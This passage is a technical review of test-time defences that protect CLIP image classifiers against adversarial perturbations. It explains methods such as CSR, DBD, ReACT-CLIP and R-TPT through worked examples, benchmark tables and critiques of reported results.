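CSR, from January 2026, derives its direction from the image's own frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies, which blurs the picture.

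Nie and colleagues filtered 1,000 ImageNet images more and more heavily and compared each embedding with the original. The embeddings of clean images changed gradually, as did those of images with random noise of up to 4/255, but the embeddings of attacked images changed abruptly, even at an attack budget of 1/255. This appears to be because CLIP is especially sensitive to middle and high frequencies, so attacks concentrate there. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255, and it left visible waves in the picture.

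The blurred copy serves both as a test and as a guide. If the cosine between the embeddings of the image and its blurred copy is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image untouched. Otherwise it looks for a perturbation of up to 4/255 that will

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(blurred x)) − cos(f(x + δ), f(x))

The first term of the defence's objective pulls the embedding towards the blurred copy, and the second, as in TTC, pushes it away from the attacked position. The defence takes three steps of size 2/255 and keeps the best-scoring result.

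Classifying the blurred copy is not enough, because blurring also removes detail that CLIP needs. On ViT-B/16 at 1/255, classifying it gave 34.5% robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 56.7%. Neither term of the objective is enough alone. On six datasets of general objects, robust accuracy was 44.7% with repulsion alone, 51.6% with attraction alone and 69.8% with both. On four specialised datasets, including satellite and tissue images, repulsion alone did better than attraction alone (30.3% against 23.3%).

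The comparison with TTC again needs care because Nie's team kept TTC's original settings on a different encoder. TTC's clean accuracy fell by almost 9 points there, so the threshold of 0.2 probably flagged too many clean images. On ViT-B/32, the model for which Xing's team chose that threshold, the group results average 40.6% for CSR and 31.0% for TTC. This lead of about 10 points is slightly smaller than SCC's lead over TTC on the same model, datasets and type of attack, and much smaller than CSR's 34-point lead on ViT-B/16.

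However, CSR has practical advantages over SCC. It needs no list of classes, so it can also protect segmentation, which labels every region of a picture. Under PGD at 4/255, it raised a CLIP-based segmentation score from 20.8 to 37.5, compared with 37.7 without an attack. It also takes only 4.2 milliseconds to process a clean image, compared with 33 for TTC, though it takes 26 milliseconds for an attacked image.

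CSR fails when the attack survives blurring. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that changes the colours of the whole image, and CSR classified only 3.7% of the images correctly, compared with 6.4% for TTC. CSR classified 57.3% correctly when the attack was a conspicuous patch in one corner.

### Attacked images that score better than clean ones

Several of these methods classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. On aircraft models at 1/255, CSR scored 31.2% on attacked images, while plain CLIP scored 23.1% on the clean originals. This happens because PGD's push carries information about the true label, as described in the first section.

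SCC's results on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two possible classes, show this most clearly. With only two classes, any image moved out of the wrong class ends up in the right one. SCC scored 70.0% on attacked images and 54.4% on clean ones. Liu and colleagues tried an idealised version that takes its target from CLIP's predictions on the clean images, which a real defender would not have. It scored 47.5% on the attacked PCAM images, so the attacked image was a better source for the target than the clean one.

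Attacks that don't use the true label remove this advantage. At 4/255 on ImageNet, CSR's robust accuracy was 60.3% under a PGD attack on the match between image and text, 46.9% when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class, and 49.7% when it only pushed the embedding away from its starting point. TTC scored 2.7%, 25.4% and 10.2% on the same three attacks. Some of CSR's drop may come from attacks that its gate missed, but 46.9% is still the relevant figure for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, because that attacker doesn't need the true label.

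## Moving the image embedding back towards its class

CLIP classifies an image by its embedding alone, so a defence can correct the embedding and leave the pixels unchanged. The defender must choose a direction and a distance for the correction. The defender can derive the direction from random noise, mild transformations, the class texts or CLIP's own confidence, and most of these corrections need no gradients through the image encoder.

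A defence often has to move an attacked embedding a long way to return it to its class. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo et al., 2026) compared attacked embeddings with the clean originals on eight datasets. On CLIP ViT-B/16, defence-unaware PGD-100 at 4/255 left an average cosine of 0.35 between the two, an angle of about 70 degrees. By comparison, rotating the embedding of the cat photograph from the earlier sections by less than four degrees was enough to change its class. PGD moves the embedding far past the class boundary because it keeps raising the loss long after the classification is wrong.

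### Towards and past a noise-averaged anchor

AOM, which Tong and colleagues presented in 2025, uses random noise to choose the direction in which to move the embedding. It applies the formula from the first section, f + α(a − f), where the anchor a is the average embedding of noisy copies of the image. In Malik and colleagues' description, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each noisy copy's embedding is rescaled to length 1 before averaging.

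Each noisy copy shifts the embedding partly in a shared direction and partly at random. Averaging ten copies keeps the shared part and cuts the random part to about a third.

A simple model shows why AOM moves past the anchor. Let c be the clean embedding and e the displacement that the attack caused, so that f = c + e. If noise undoes a fraction ρ of the displacement, the anchor is c + (1 − ρ)e, and the corrected embedding is

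c + (1 − αρ)e

When ρ is 0.4, stopping at the anchor (α = 1) leaves 60% of the displacement. An α of 2.5 removes all of it, and a larger α moves the embedding past its clean position.

For example, take a two-dimensional embedding and let the first coordinate be the image's score for "cat" and the second its score for "dog". A clean cat photograph has the embedding (0.80, 0.60), and an attack moves it to (0.60, 0.80). Three altered copies of the attacked image have embeddings (0.66, 0.70), (0.72, 0.72) and (0.66, 0.74). Their average, the anchor, is (0.68, 0.72), so the correction moves the attacked embedding in the direction (0.08, −0.08).

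| α | Corrected embedding | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | dog |
| 1 | (0.68, 0.72) | dog |
| 2.5 | (0.80, 0.60) | cat |
| 7 | (1.16, 0.24) | cat |

Rescaling the result to length 1 would not change which score is higher.

A clean image has no displacement to undo, so the same step only magnifies the shift caused by the noise. Suppose a clean cat photograph is at (0.72, 0.69) and its noisy copies are shifted by (−0.01, 0.01) on average. A step with α = 1 moves it to (0.71, 0.70), where it is still classified as a cat, but a step with α = 7 moves it to (0.65, 0.76), where it is classified as a dog.

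Malik's team ran AOM on every image with σ = 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels) and α = 1.2. On ViT-B/32 and 12 datasets, AOM's robust accuracy under defence-unaware PGD-10 was 55.9% at 1/255, 49.6% at 4/255, 30.8% at 8/255 and 13.3% at 16/255. The attacks targeted only images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, so CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5% is in practice the ceiling. The drop at large budgets fits the model if the noise undoes a smaller fraction of a stronger attack while α stays the same.

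In Malik's tests, AOM's robust accuracy was more than 20 points higher than TTC's, but Fu and Zhang list it as lower, at 34.7% against 38.7%. Their figures are averages over nine datasets, with the same model and attack at 1/255. AOM lowered clean accuracy by 16 points in Malik's tests but by only 3 in Fu and Zhang's list, so the second version probably used weaker noise or a shorter step. AOM's rank among defences therefore depends on settings that can vary under the same name.

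### Anchors made from transformed copies

ATAC (November 2025) and DBD (2026) keep AOM's formula but build the anchor from transformed copies of the image. ATAC averages the embeddings of its five flipped and rotated views and applies the correction with α = 7 whenever its gate opens.

The sign of the correction in the *ATAC* paper is probably a mistake. Both the text and the pseudocode define each shift as the original embedding minus the view's embedding, then add α times the average shift. This pushes the embedding away from the views, and in the example would move it to (0.04, 1.36), deep inside "dog". DBD subtracts in the opposite order, which moves the embedding towards the views. ATAC's high accuracy makes sense only with DBD's sign. Anyone implementing the method can check this by trying both signs on a few attacked images.

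ATAC's accuracy hardly changes once α is 3 or more. Before rescaling, the corrected score for class k is

sₖ + α · (average change in sₖ across the views)

and with a large α the second term dominates. ATAC then mostly picks the class whose score rises most when the image is flipped or rotated, and the original scores matter little.

DBD uses more views and treats flagged and unflagged images differently:

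1. Make 31 altered copies: 16 random crops with rescaling and flipping, 3 with fewer brightness levels, 3 with JPEG compression, 6 with Gaussian noise and 3 with blurring filters.
2. Keep the 16 copies for which CLIP's class probabilities have the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident predictions.
3. Average their embeddings to get the anchor a, and compute the direction-agreement score S.
4. If S is at most 0.8, the image is probably clean. Use the anchor as its embedding.
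5. If S is above 0.8, the image is probably attacked. Use f + 2.5(a − f).

These two cases make up DBD's two-stream rule. Unlike ATAC, DBD also changes images that it treats as clean, because averaging over views tends to improve accuracy on them slightly. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 and the factor of 2.5 on ImageNet's validation images.

On ViT-B/16 under defence-unaware PGD-100 at 4/255, the cosine between the correction and the true direction back to the clean embedding was about 0.95 on all five datasets tested. The cosine with the direction to the average embedding of the correct class was about 0.90. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so under this attack the views can be used to estimate the direction back to the clean embedding.

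The distance an embedding moves matters as much as the direction. Averaged over 15 datasets and three combinations of model and attack, stopping at the anchor gave a robust accuracy of 34.8%, while going 2.5 times as far gave 92.1%. Moving every image embedding this far reduced clean accuracy from 61.5% to 58.9%. The two-stream rule restored it to 61.2% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

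The table compares both methods with R-TPT, the prompt-based defence. All figures are percentages. The attackers did not know about the defences. ResNet-50 is a CLIP model with an older type of image encoder.

| Method | Model | Datasets | Attack | Plain CLIP, clean | Method, clean | Method, robust | R-TPT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | 13 | PGD-10, 1/255 | 62.57 | 61.37 | 59.99 | 50.65 |
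| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | 13 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 62.57 | 60.20 | 80.94 | 33.05 |
| DBD | ResNet-50 | 10 | PGD-10, 1/255 | 60.1 | 60.0 | 87.1 | 46.8 |
| DBD | ViT-B/32 | 10 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 91.3 | 38.1 |
| DBD | ViT-B/16 | 10 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 93.8 | 43.2 |

(Clean accuracy cannot depend on the attack, so the two ATAC rows probably come from slightly different settings.)

At 4/255, ATAC classified 80.94% of attacked images correctly but only 60.20% of clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, it scored 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones. Undoing the attack could at best restore clean accuracy, and the extra accuracy comes from the true label, which PGD's perturbation reveals. When Liu's team instead used CLIP's own predictions as the labels for the attack, DBD's robust accuracy on six datasets was 66.8%,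 just below plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%. That is still a strong result against an attacker unaware of the defence, but both ATAC and DBD lose most of their robustness at 4/255 against attackers who know about them.

Under AutoAttack, the surplus shrinks to one or two points. ATAC scored 60.2% on six datasets against an extended version of AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 81.4% under PGD and 59.1% on clean images. At the same budget, DBD on ViT-B/32 scored 65.8% under AutoAttack on six datasets, where plain CLIP scored 63.5% on clean images. However, Liu's team lowered DBD's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for this test. They also doubled the factor from 2.5 to 5 for FGSM, a one-step attack. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect cannot make such changes, so accuracy with the standard settings may be lower.

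Both methods are fast. *ATAC* reports a processing time of about 18 milliseconds per image, compared with 21 for TTC and 916 for R-TPT on the same graphics card. DBD took 25 milliseconds in its own test. Neither needs a list of classes to compute the correction, but DBD needs one to select its most confident views.

### Making the embedding more likely

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that clean embeddings are common in some regions of the space and attacked ones end up elsewhere, so the defender can move an embedding towards higher likelihood. Earlier purification methods did this with pixels, using a generative model of natural images.

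Their argument for working on embeddings rests on a lower bound for a quantity they call purification risk, which measures how far the correction departs from an exact reversal of the attack. The bound is low when attacked inputs have a very low likelihood and the likelihood changes smoothly around them. On 512 ImageNet images, a diffusion model of pixels barely separated attacked images from clean ones, while likelihoods computed on CLIP's embeddings separated them far better. This supports working on embeddings, but the risk can still be high when its lower bound is low.

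CLIPure has two versions. One estimates likelihood with the diffusion model that the image generator DALL-E 2 uses to generate CLIP image embeddings. The other uses the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of the text "a photo of a." with no class name, which avoids a generative model and makes the defence two or three orders of magnitude faster. Both versions rescale the image embedding to length 1 during the correction, because changes in length can otherwise stall the correction.

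The cosine version has a geometric limitation. Let z be the image embedding and b the embedding of the blank prompt. The gradient of their cosine always lies in the plane that contains z and b, so the corrected embedding is pz + qb for some numbers p and q, and the score for class k is

p(z · tₖ) + q(b · tₖ)

Both p and q are positive as long as the embedding moves towards b without passing it. The first term then keeps the attacked ranking, and the second favours the classes whose prompts are most similar to the blank prompt, whatever the image shows. In the two-dimensional example, if the blank prompt lies midway between "cat" and "dog", both scores rise equally and the answer stays "dog".

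CLIPure's reported robustness is therefore surprising. Under AutoAttack, it reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 and 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The limitation doesn't apply to the diffusion version, which can move an embedding in any direction. If the cosine version is equally robust, either its steps carry the embedding past the blank prompt, which makes p negative and reverses the attacked ranking, or AutoAttack failed to find useful gradients. The paper describes AutoAttack as adaptive, but the attack adapts its own step size and was not designed against this defence. An operator should attack the cosine version directly before relying on it.

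### Matching several views to several descriptions

COLA, from October 2025, uses the class texts themselves. It first projects the image embedding onto the main directions of the text subspace. As an earlier section showed, this step alone adds little accuracy. Zhu and colleagues prove that projection brings the similarity between two attacked images closer to its clean value. But the proof assumes that clean image embeddings lie entirely inside the text subspace, which is hard to reconcile with the modality gap.

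The larger gain comes from the second step, which compares a set of image views with a set of descriptions for each class. The views are the original image and random crops, flips and rescalings of it. The descriptions are the standard prompt and more detailed ones that a language model wrote. For view n and description m, the cost of a match is

C(n, m) = 1 − cos(projected view n, description m)

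Each view and each description has a weight, and the weights on each side add up to 1. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to assign the weight of the views to the descriptions:

minimise over T: Σ T(n, m) · C(n, m)

where T(n, m) is the weight moved from view n to description m, and all the weight on both sides must be used. COLA picks the class with the lowest total cost.

Suppose one view shows a dog's head and another shows its legs on a beach, and the class has one description for each. Each matching pair has a distance of 0.68, and each mismatched pair has a distance of 0.76. Averaging all four gives 0.72, so the classifier picks a wrong class whose pairs all have a distance of 0.70. Optimal transport uses only the matching pairs, so the distance is 0.68 and the classifier picks the right class. A crop that an attack affects less can benefit in the same way, because it doesn't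 have to match every description.

COLA is meant to give confident views more weight, but the printed formula is missing a minus sign in the exponent. It weights each view by the exponential of its entropy, which favours the least confident views.

COLA averages 46.2% robust accuracy on Fu and Zhang's nine datasets, 11.5 points more than AOM, when tested with ViT-B/32 against PGD-10 attacks at 1/255 that don't take the defence into account. Its clean accuracy is 62.0%, compared with 59.6% for plain CLIP, and the richer descriptions probably explain much of this gain. Its lead over TTC is 7.5 points under PGD but only about half that under a Carlini-Wagner attack. COLA needs a fixed list of classes and a set of descriptions for each, so it suits a classifier better than a general search engine.

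### Steering by confidence

T-VSS, from June 2026, uses the views to decide where the embedding may move and CLIP's confidence to decide where it does move. It works as follows:

1. Encode the image and 63 altered copies. Subtract the original embedding from each copy's embedding.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to these differences, and keep the fewest directions that account for 90% of their squared length.
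3. Give each view a weight according to how closely it agrees with its five nearest neighbours among the other views.
4. Find one shift within the chosen directions that lowers the weighted entropy of the predictions when added to every view.
5. Average the class probabilities of the shifted views, using the same weights.

Step 2 shows the same pattern that ATAC and DBD use. On ViT-B/16, clean images needed 12.8 directions on average but attacked images needed only 1.8, because the copies of an attacked image nearly all shift the same way. When Jang and colleagues replaced these directions with the same number of random ones, robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 38.2%.

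The table shows average accuracy (%) over eight datasets. TTP, the padding method from the section on detection, also optimises the border it adds to each image. The attackers do not know about the defence.

| Model | Attack | Plain CLIP, clean | T-VSS, clean | T-VSS, robust | R-TPT, robust | TTP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD-7, 1/255 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 48.5 | 45.2 | 38.1 |
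| ViT-B/16 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 45.8 | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 |

Most of this robustness comes from the weighted average over views. On ViT-B/16, the average without the shift scored 38.4%. The shift added 7.4 points but raised the cosine similarity with the clean embedding only from 0.35 to 0.37.

The embedding moves so little because T-VSS takes a single step with AdamW, whose first step changes each coefficient by about the learning rate, here 0.1, however large the gradient is. With two directions, the shift has a length of about 0.14, while the attacked embedding is about 1.14 from the clean one. Clean images have more directions, so T-VSS moves them further, by about 0.36. Taking five steps instead of one raised robust accuracy on ResNet-50 from 48.5% to 51.3% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

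Lower entropy also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a shift can make CLIP more confident in the wrong class. DBD avoids this by following the direction the views share, and it moves the embedding much further. On Caltech101 with ViT-B/32 at 4/255, DBD scored 98.8% on attacked images and T-VSS scored 76.6%, though DBD's figure includes the surplus from the true label.

DBD lost its advantage on an encoder that had undergone adversarial fine-tuning. With a TeCoA encoder on the same dataset and at the same budget, robust accuracy was 44.3% for the encoder alone, 60.9% with DBD and 62.4% with T-VSS. Clean accuracy fell from 79.3% to 70.9% with DBD, but only to 77.0% with T-VSS. Jang's team had kept DBD's threshold from plain CLIP, and that threshold probably no longer separated clean from attacked images well. Over all eight datasets, T-VSS raised the TeCoA encoder's robust accuracy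 from 12.3% to 22.0%, so correcting the embedding can add to the protection of a fixed defence.

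## Setting the strength of the correction for each image

Most defences correct flagged images with a strength set in advance, but Brahma and Biswas point out that a real user doesn't know how strong an attack is. ReACT-CLIP, from August 2026, instead estimates how much correction each image needs. Against attackers unaware of the defence, its accuracy stays near 60% at attack budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. The earlier methods in the same tests all fall below 10% by 24/255.

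### Why no single strength works

AOM starts from the finding in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) that adding Gaussian noise to images already helps CLIP a great deal. The method has two settings, the noise level σ of the copies and the size α of the step towards their average.

In the simple model from the previous section, noise undoes a fraction ρ of the attack's displacement, and the correction leaves 1 − αρ of it. Suppose that noise with σ = 0.1 undoes 60% of a weak attack but only 10% of a strong one. With α = 1.2, the correction leaves 28% of the weak attack's displacement and 88% of the strong one's. An α of 10 would remove the strong attack completely, but it would also multiply by ten any shift that the noise itself causes. Stronger noise avoids this problem by raising ρ, but it hides details that CLIP needs to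 tell similar classes apart.

Malik and colleagues measured this trade-off on CLIP ViT-B/32 by varying σ with α held constant, using a PGD-10 attacker unaware of the defence. Weak attacks needed little noise and stronger attacks needed progressively more, but clean accuracy fell as the noise increased. In *Beyond False Stability*, they had already found that uniform noise of 4/255 gave no useful protection against PGD-100 at 4/255, while noise of 48/255 restored much of the lost accuracy.

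A gate leaves most clean images uncorrected, but it controls only whether an image is corrected, not how strongly. Kim and Um criticise TTC's on-off gate for this reason.

Tests at only one or two budgets can miss the problem. In the ReACT-CLIP comparison, DefendCLIP used the same settings at every budget and scored 47.4% at 1/255 and 46.9% at 4/255, but 28.1% at 8/255 and 10.6% at 16/255.

### An earlier attempt

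ReACT-CLIP was not the first method to vary the strength. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, extended TTC with a noise level that depends on the image. Their score τ is the embedding's relative drift under uniform noise of 32/255 minus its relative drift under noise of 4/255. The counterattack then starts from Gaussian noise of strength kσ, where

k = exp(τ − 0.32), with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 6

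and σ comes from a self-attention layer that processes the image's embedding. A τ of 0.8 gives a k of 1.6. The usable range is narrower than the limits suggest, because k reaches 6 only at a τ of 2.1. If noise leaves the length of the embedding roughly unchanged, τ cannot exceed 2.

For images with a τ of 0.32 or less, FPT-Noise usually also shrinks the finished counterattack, multiplying it by exp(10(τ − 0.32)). A τ of 0.22 reduces the counterattack to 37% of its size.

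On 16 datasets with ViT-B/32, FPT-Noise reached 55.1% robust accuracy under defence-unaware PGD-10 at 1/255, compared with 39.2% for TTC, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. FPT-Noise used two counterattack steps at every budget up to 8/255, while TTC used five at 4/255.

When Deng and colleagues replaced the image-specific noise with ordinary random noise, robust accuracy dropped to 20.4%. The drop is weak evidence that adapting to each image helps, because the replacement noise may have been weaker. They also say their method of setting σ needs no pre-training, so the layer has no obvious way to learn how much noise suits each image.

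### How ReACT-CLIP chooses the noise

ReACT-CLIP builds on the relative drift r, which DefendCLIP uses only as a gate. Malik and colleagues found that average r rises with the attack budget on all 12 of their datasets, while the drift at either noise level alone does not. On most datasets, drift under the weaker noise shrinks as attacks get stronger, which raises r.

The researchers converted r into a noise level by calibrating once on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 257 classes:

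1. Attack the images with PGD-10 at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, using plain CLIP's gradients.
2. Compute the average r at each budget.
3. At each budget, try a range of noise levels with α held constant, and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy after correction.
4. Fit a straight line to the four pairs of average r and best noise level.

The result is

σ = 0.03 + 0.042r

For each new image, ReACT-CLIP computes r and averages the embeddings of ten copies of the image with added noise of level σ to get the anchor a. If the sum of r and the instability score J is at least 0.7, the gate's threshold, ReACT-CLIP replaces the embedding f with f + 2(a − f).

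Three invented images show how the noise level and the gate work together.

| Image | Drift, weaker noise | Drift, stronger noise | r | σ | J | r + J | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.05 | 0.45 | left alone |
| Weakly attacked | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.25 | 0.85 | corrected with mild noise |
| Strongly attacked | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 0.240 | 0.10 | 5.10 | corrected with strong noise |

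On the usual scale of 0 to 255, these noise levels are about 12, 14 and 61. DefendCLIP, which uses a threshold of 0.35 for r, would have corrected the clean image too, using σ = 0.1, about twice the lowest of these levels. ReACT-CLIP's rule reaches σ = 0.1 only when r is about 1.7.

### Accuracy across attack budgets

The main comparison covers 12 datasets, using ViT-B/32 and a PGD-10 attacker that is unaware of the defence. The practical ceiling is again plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. SS-TPT adjusts the text prompts for each image. All figures are percentages.

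| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 62.57 | 32.35 | 23.31 | 9.74 | 5.52 |
| DOC | 62.87 | 43.65 | 32.44 | 9.77 | 2.08 |
| MAC | 66.14 | 23.72 | 33.29 | 18.98 | 8.75 |
| SS-TPT | 63.27 | 55.19 | 36.66 | 24.22 | 13.10 |
| AOM | 50.60 | 55.86 | 49.62 | 30.83 | 13.33 |
| DefendCLIP | 62.70 | 47.42 | 46.85 | 28.14 | 10.64 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38 | 58.47 | 61.04 | 59.92 | 59.83 |

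AOM is the best earlier method at every budget. ReACT-CLIP leads it by less than 3 points at 1/255 and by 46.5 points at 16/255. Against the subtlest attacks, the main gain over AOM is therefore in clean accuracy, which is almost 15 points higher. Some methods beat ReACT-CLIP on individual datasets at 1/255. On CIFAR-10, for example, SS-TPT scored 73.7% and ReACT-CLIP scored 71.9%. From 4/255 upwards, ReACT-CLIP was the most accurate on all 12 datasets.

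Its accuracy also held at budgets larger than those used for calibration, at 58.6% for 24/255 and 58.9% for 32/255, where the best earlier results were 7.3% and 4.8%. The rule sets no upper limit on the noise, so it can keep increasing the correction as r grows.

Caltech256 is one of the 12 test datasets, but leaving it out hardly affects the comparison, as ReACT-CLIP's average at 16/255 falls only to 58.4%. Malik's team also used these same datasets to support its choices of α = 2 and the 0.7 threshold, so ImageNet and its four variants, which include sketches and artistic renditions, provide a more independent test. With five images per class for ImageNet, ReACT-CLIP's average accuracy over the five sets stayed between 41.3% and 43.0% at all four budgets, while the best earlier result fell from 40.5% to 10.4%. ReACT-CLIP's clean accuracy was 45.8%, about 5 points below SS-TPT's. On the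 sketches at 1/255, AOM scored 36.4% and ReACT-CLIP 31.3%.

The next table gives ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy (%) under other defence-unaware attacks, averaged over nine of the 12 datasets. Its clean accuracy on these nine was 64.59%.

| Attack | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Best earlier method, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 58.99 | 63.67 | 63.37 | 64.25 | 18.23 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10 steps | 56.40 | 59.69 | 57.29 | 57.19 | 16.42 |
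| AutoAttack | 57.85 | 60.84 | 58.89 | 58.96 | 17.14 |

Under PGD-10 at 16/255, ReACT-CLIP averages 58.8% on the same nine datasets, so an attack with ten times as many steps did less damage. This is likely because a longer attack leaves more information about the true label for the correction to use, even when the attacker alters only images that CLIP classifies correctly. Accuracy that stays flat as attacks get stronger can also mean the attacks never properly tested the defence.

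### How much the rule contributes

To isolate the effect of the rule, Malik and colleagues compared it with a fixed anchor at σ = 0.1, using r alone as the gate in both cases. Robust accuracy at 16/255 was 10.64% with the fixed anchor and 60.50% with the fitted noise level. They attribute the whole difference of almost 50 points to the rule. However, the fixed-anchor results are identical to DefendCLIP's in the main comparison, where DefendCLIP used α = 1.2, while ReACT-CLIP uses α = 2. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger α, and the team's separate tests of α help to estimate how much.

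| Noise level | α | Gate | Clean (%) | 1/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 1.2 | r | 62.7 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Fitted to r | 1.2 | r + J | 66.0 | 50.3 | 40.2 |
| Fitted to r | 2.0 | r | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| Fitted to r | 2.0 | r + J | 65.4 | 58.5 | 59.8 |

At 16/255 both gates catch every attack, so the choice of gate hardly matters. The fitted noise level accounts for about 30 points of the gain and the larger α for about 20. At 1/255, the fitted noise level seems to add almost nothing by itself. The better gate adds 4.7 points at α = 2, and a similar gain at α = 1.2 would explain the whole difference between the first two rows.

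Malik's team argues that the two changes should be used together, because a step of α = 2 with a single fixed noise level risks overcorrecting clean and weakly attacked images. The ablation does not include a fixed anchor at α = 2, which would test this directly.

The exact shape of the rule matters little. The researchers fitted a logistic function and a power law to the same four calibration points, and both gave similar accuracy to the straight line. The important property seems to be that the noise increases with r. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three noisy copies, and using three instead of ten would halve the number of passes through the encoder from 14 to 7.

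### Where the rule can fail

The calibration is based on averages, so it shows that budgets with a higher average r need more noise, but not that images with a higher r need more noise than others attacked at the same budget. A simple test would be to give every image at a given budget the average noise level for that budget and check whether accuracy falls.

The rule also stays fixed after calibration, so two images with the same r get the same noise whatever they show. At 16/255, ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy was 97% of plain CLIP's clean accuracy on STL10, which has ten broad classes of objects, but only 76% on aircraft models. Noise strong enough to undo the attack probably also hides the small details that distinguish one aircraft from another.

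All four calibration points came from PGD-10 attacks. The results for Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack suggest that the rule also works for other attacks that make small changes across the whole image. Malik's team did not test conspicuous patches or changes to an image's colours, which might need a different amount of noise at the same r. All the tests used ViT-B/32, so an operator using another encoder should repeat the calibration, preferably with images from the intended application and more than one type of attack.

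All the attacks in these tests targeted plain CLIP. An attacker who knows the rule could try to keep r low while still changing the predicted class. If an attack at 16/255 produced an r of only 0.5, ReACT-CLIP would set σ to 0.051, a level suited to weak attacks, and if J were below 0.2, it would not correct the image at all. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a 2026 paper, reports that six recent test-time defences for CLIP fail under basic defence-aware attacks. It identifies the fundamental weakness as their reliance on a measured difference between clean and attacked images.

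## Adapting the text prompts for each image

The corrections described so far change the image or its embedding, but CLIP's prediction also depends on the embeddings of the class texts. Prompt-based defences instead adjust the texts for each image. They usually need no gate to separate clean images from attacked ones, since they run the same procedure on both. Tuning the texts adds only a few percentage points of robust accuracy, and most of the protection comes from averaging CLIP's predictions over many altered copies of the image. Tuning extra vectors inside the image encoder improves robustness more, because it also changes the image embedding.

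### Test-time prompt tuning

CLIP's text encoder turns the words of a prompt into vectors before processing them. These vectors need not correspond to real words, so a method can start from the four vectors for "a photo of a" and adjust them by gradient descent. The class name stays as it is, and all classes share the same four vectors. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022 to help CLIP with unfamiliar kinds of images, does this separately for each image:

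1. Make 63 altered copies of the image, for example by cropping and flipping it. With the original, this gives 64 views.
2. Keep the few views for which CLIP's prediction is most certain.
3. Average their class probabilities, and take one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.
4. Classify the original image with the adjusted prompts, then reset them.

In step 3, TPT minimises H(p̄), where p̄ is the average prediction and

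H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

is its entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and highest when all classes are equally likely. On a clean image, this rewards prompts that lead the views to one confident answer.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, explain why the objective misfires under attack. They split it into two terms:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_b) + average of KL(p_b ‖ p̄)

where p_b is the prediction for view b. The first term measures how uncertain the individual views are, and the second how much they differ from their average.

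An attacked image easily passes the selection in step 2 because CLIP's wrong prediction has such high confidence. Suppose CLIP gives an attacked cat photograph 99% "dog", but gives 70% and 60% "cat" to two altered copies in which cropping has partly broken the attack. The average is 56% "dog". Its entropy is 0.69, of which 0.45 is the average entropy of the individual views and 0.24 comes from the disagreement between them. A gradient step on this average favours "dog", although CLIP classified two of the three views correctly.

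R-TPT drops the second term and lowers the entropy of each view separately. In the example, the two copies now pull the prompts towards "cat", and the attacked original has little effect because its entropy is already near zero. The change doesn't help if the model misclassifies most of the selected views, since lowering each view's entropy only reinforces its current prediction.

### How much the tuning contributes

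R-TPT also replaces step 4. It classifies all 64 views with the adjusted prompts and averages the results, giving more weight to views whose embeddings are similar to those of their nearest neighbours among the other views. The embedding of an attacked original is far from those of its altered copies, so its weight is close to zero.

The table shows what each part adds, measured by average accuracy (%) over ImageNet and four of its variants. The model is CLIP ResNet-50, and the attacker uses PGD-7 at 1/255 against plain CLIP without knowing about the defence.

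| Final prediction | Prompt tuning | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only | no | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| Original image only | yes | 47.2 | 0.7 |
| Simple average over views | no | 42.7 | 29.5 |
| Simple average over views | yes | 46.7 | 34.2 |
| Weighted average over views | no | 44.8 | 33.4 |
| Weighted average over views | yes | 47.1 | 35.4 |

Tuning alone barely protects CLIP, while a simple average without tuning brings robust accuracy to 29.5%. With a weighted average, tuning adds only 2 points of robust accuracy and slightly more clean accuracy. The second row matches TPT's published results exactly, so it probably uses TPT's objective. If so, the table doesn't isolate the benefit of dropping the second term.

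Tuning the texts does so little partly because of the geometry. A strong attack moves the image embedding so far that the texts would also have to move a long way to compensate. All classes also share the same four vectors, so part of any adjustment moves every class text in a similar direction. Like the shift that closes the modality gap, this common movement barely affects the ranking.

### Better views

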